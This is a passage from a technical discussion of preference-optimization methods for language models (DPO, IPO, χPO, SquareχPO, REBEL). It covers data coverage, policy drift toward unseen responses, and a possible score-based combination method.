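The two explanations overlap, since continually widening the gap is one way to drive a policy towards responses outside the data. IPO may have helped the largest Pythia model because its target kept the policy closer to the reference model. But a limit on the gap can only slow the drift. It doesn't control which unseen responses gain the lost probability, and the tree experiment shows that they can gain it even when the target is finite.

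Coverage explains more of the evidence, particularly the contrast between supported and unsupported responses, but not all of it. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Tang and colleagues in which neither the coverage nor the quality of the stored data convincingly accounted for the advantage of online training. Nguyen and colleagues instead attribute that advantage to DPO restraining the policy only weakly once it has moved.

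Coverage methods also depend on an estimate of which responses the data covers. χPO and importance sampling both base this estimate on the reference model's probabilities. That is reasonable if the reference model generated the training responses, but other models generated those in UltraFeedback. A response can then be likely under the reference model but absent from the data, or the other way round. BSPO estimates the data's distribution directly, but this relies on another learnt prediction.

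Some methods already combine a target gap with protection against drift. Fisch and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the reference model's responses likely, but published no curve of quality during training. REBEL and online RPO fit score differences on newly written responses, so the data cover what the policy writes, but the reward model must then score responses that its own training data may not cover. In NVIDIA's experiment with a learnt reward model, the failure occurred in that model.

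Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) come closer to a combination for stored pairs with *SquareχPO*, which keeps χPO's implicit reward but replaces the log loss with a squared loss on the probability that the chosen response wins. They designed it to protect against corrupted labels and preserve privacy, and its loss fits the preference labels rather than a reward model's score differences.

None of the coverage methods described here uses a score-based target on stored pairs. One could build such a method by putting χPO's implicit reward into the distillation loss, so that β times the difference in z + log z must match the difference in scores. A near-tie would then have a small target, and an overrated response would gain far less probability than under DPO's formula. The reward model's errors would still affect the targets. Testing whether the combination is better than either part would require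 tracking the gold score well past its peak.
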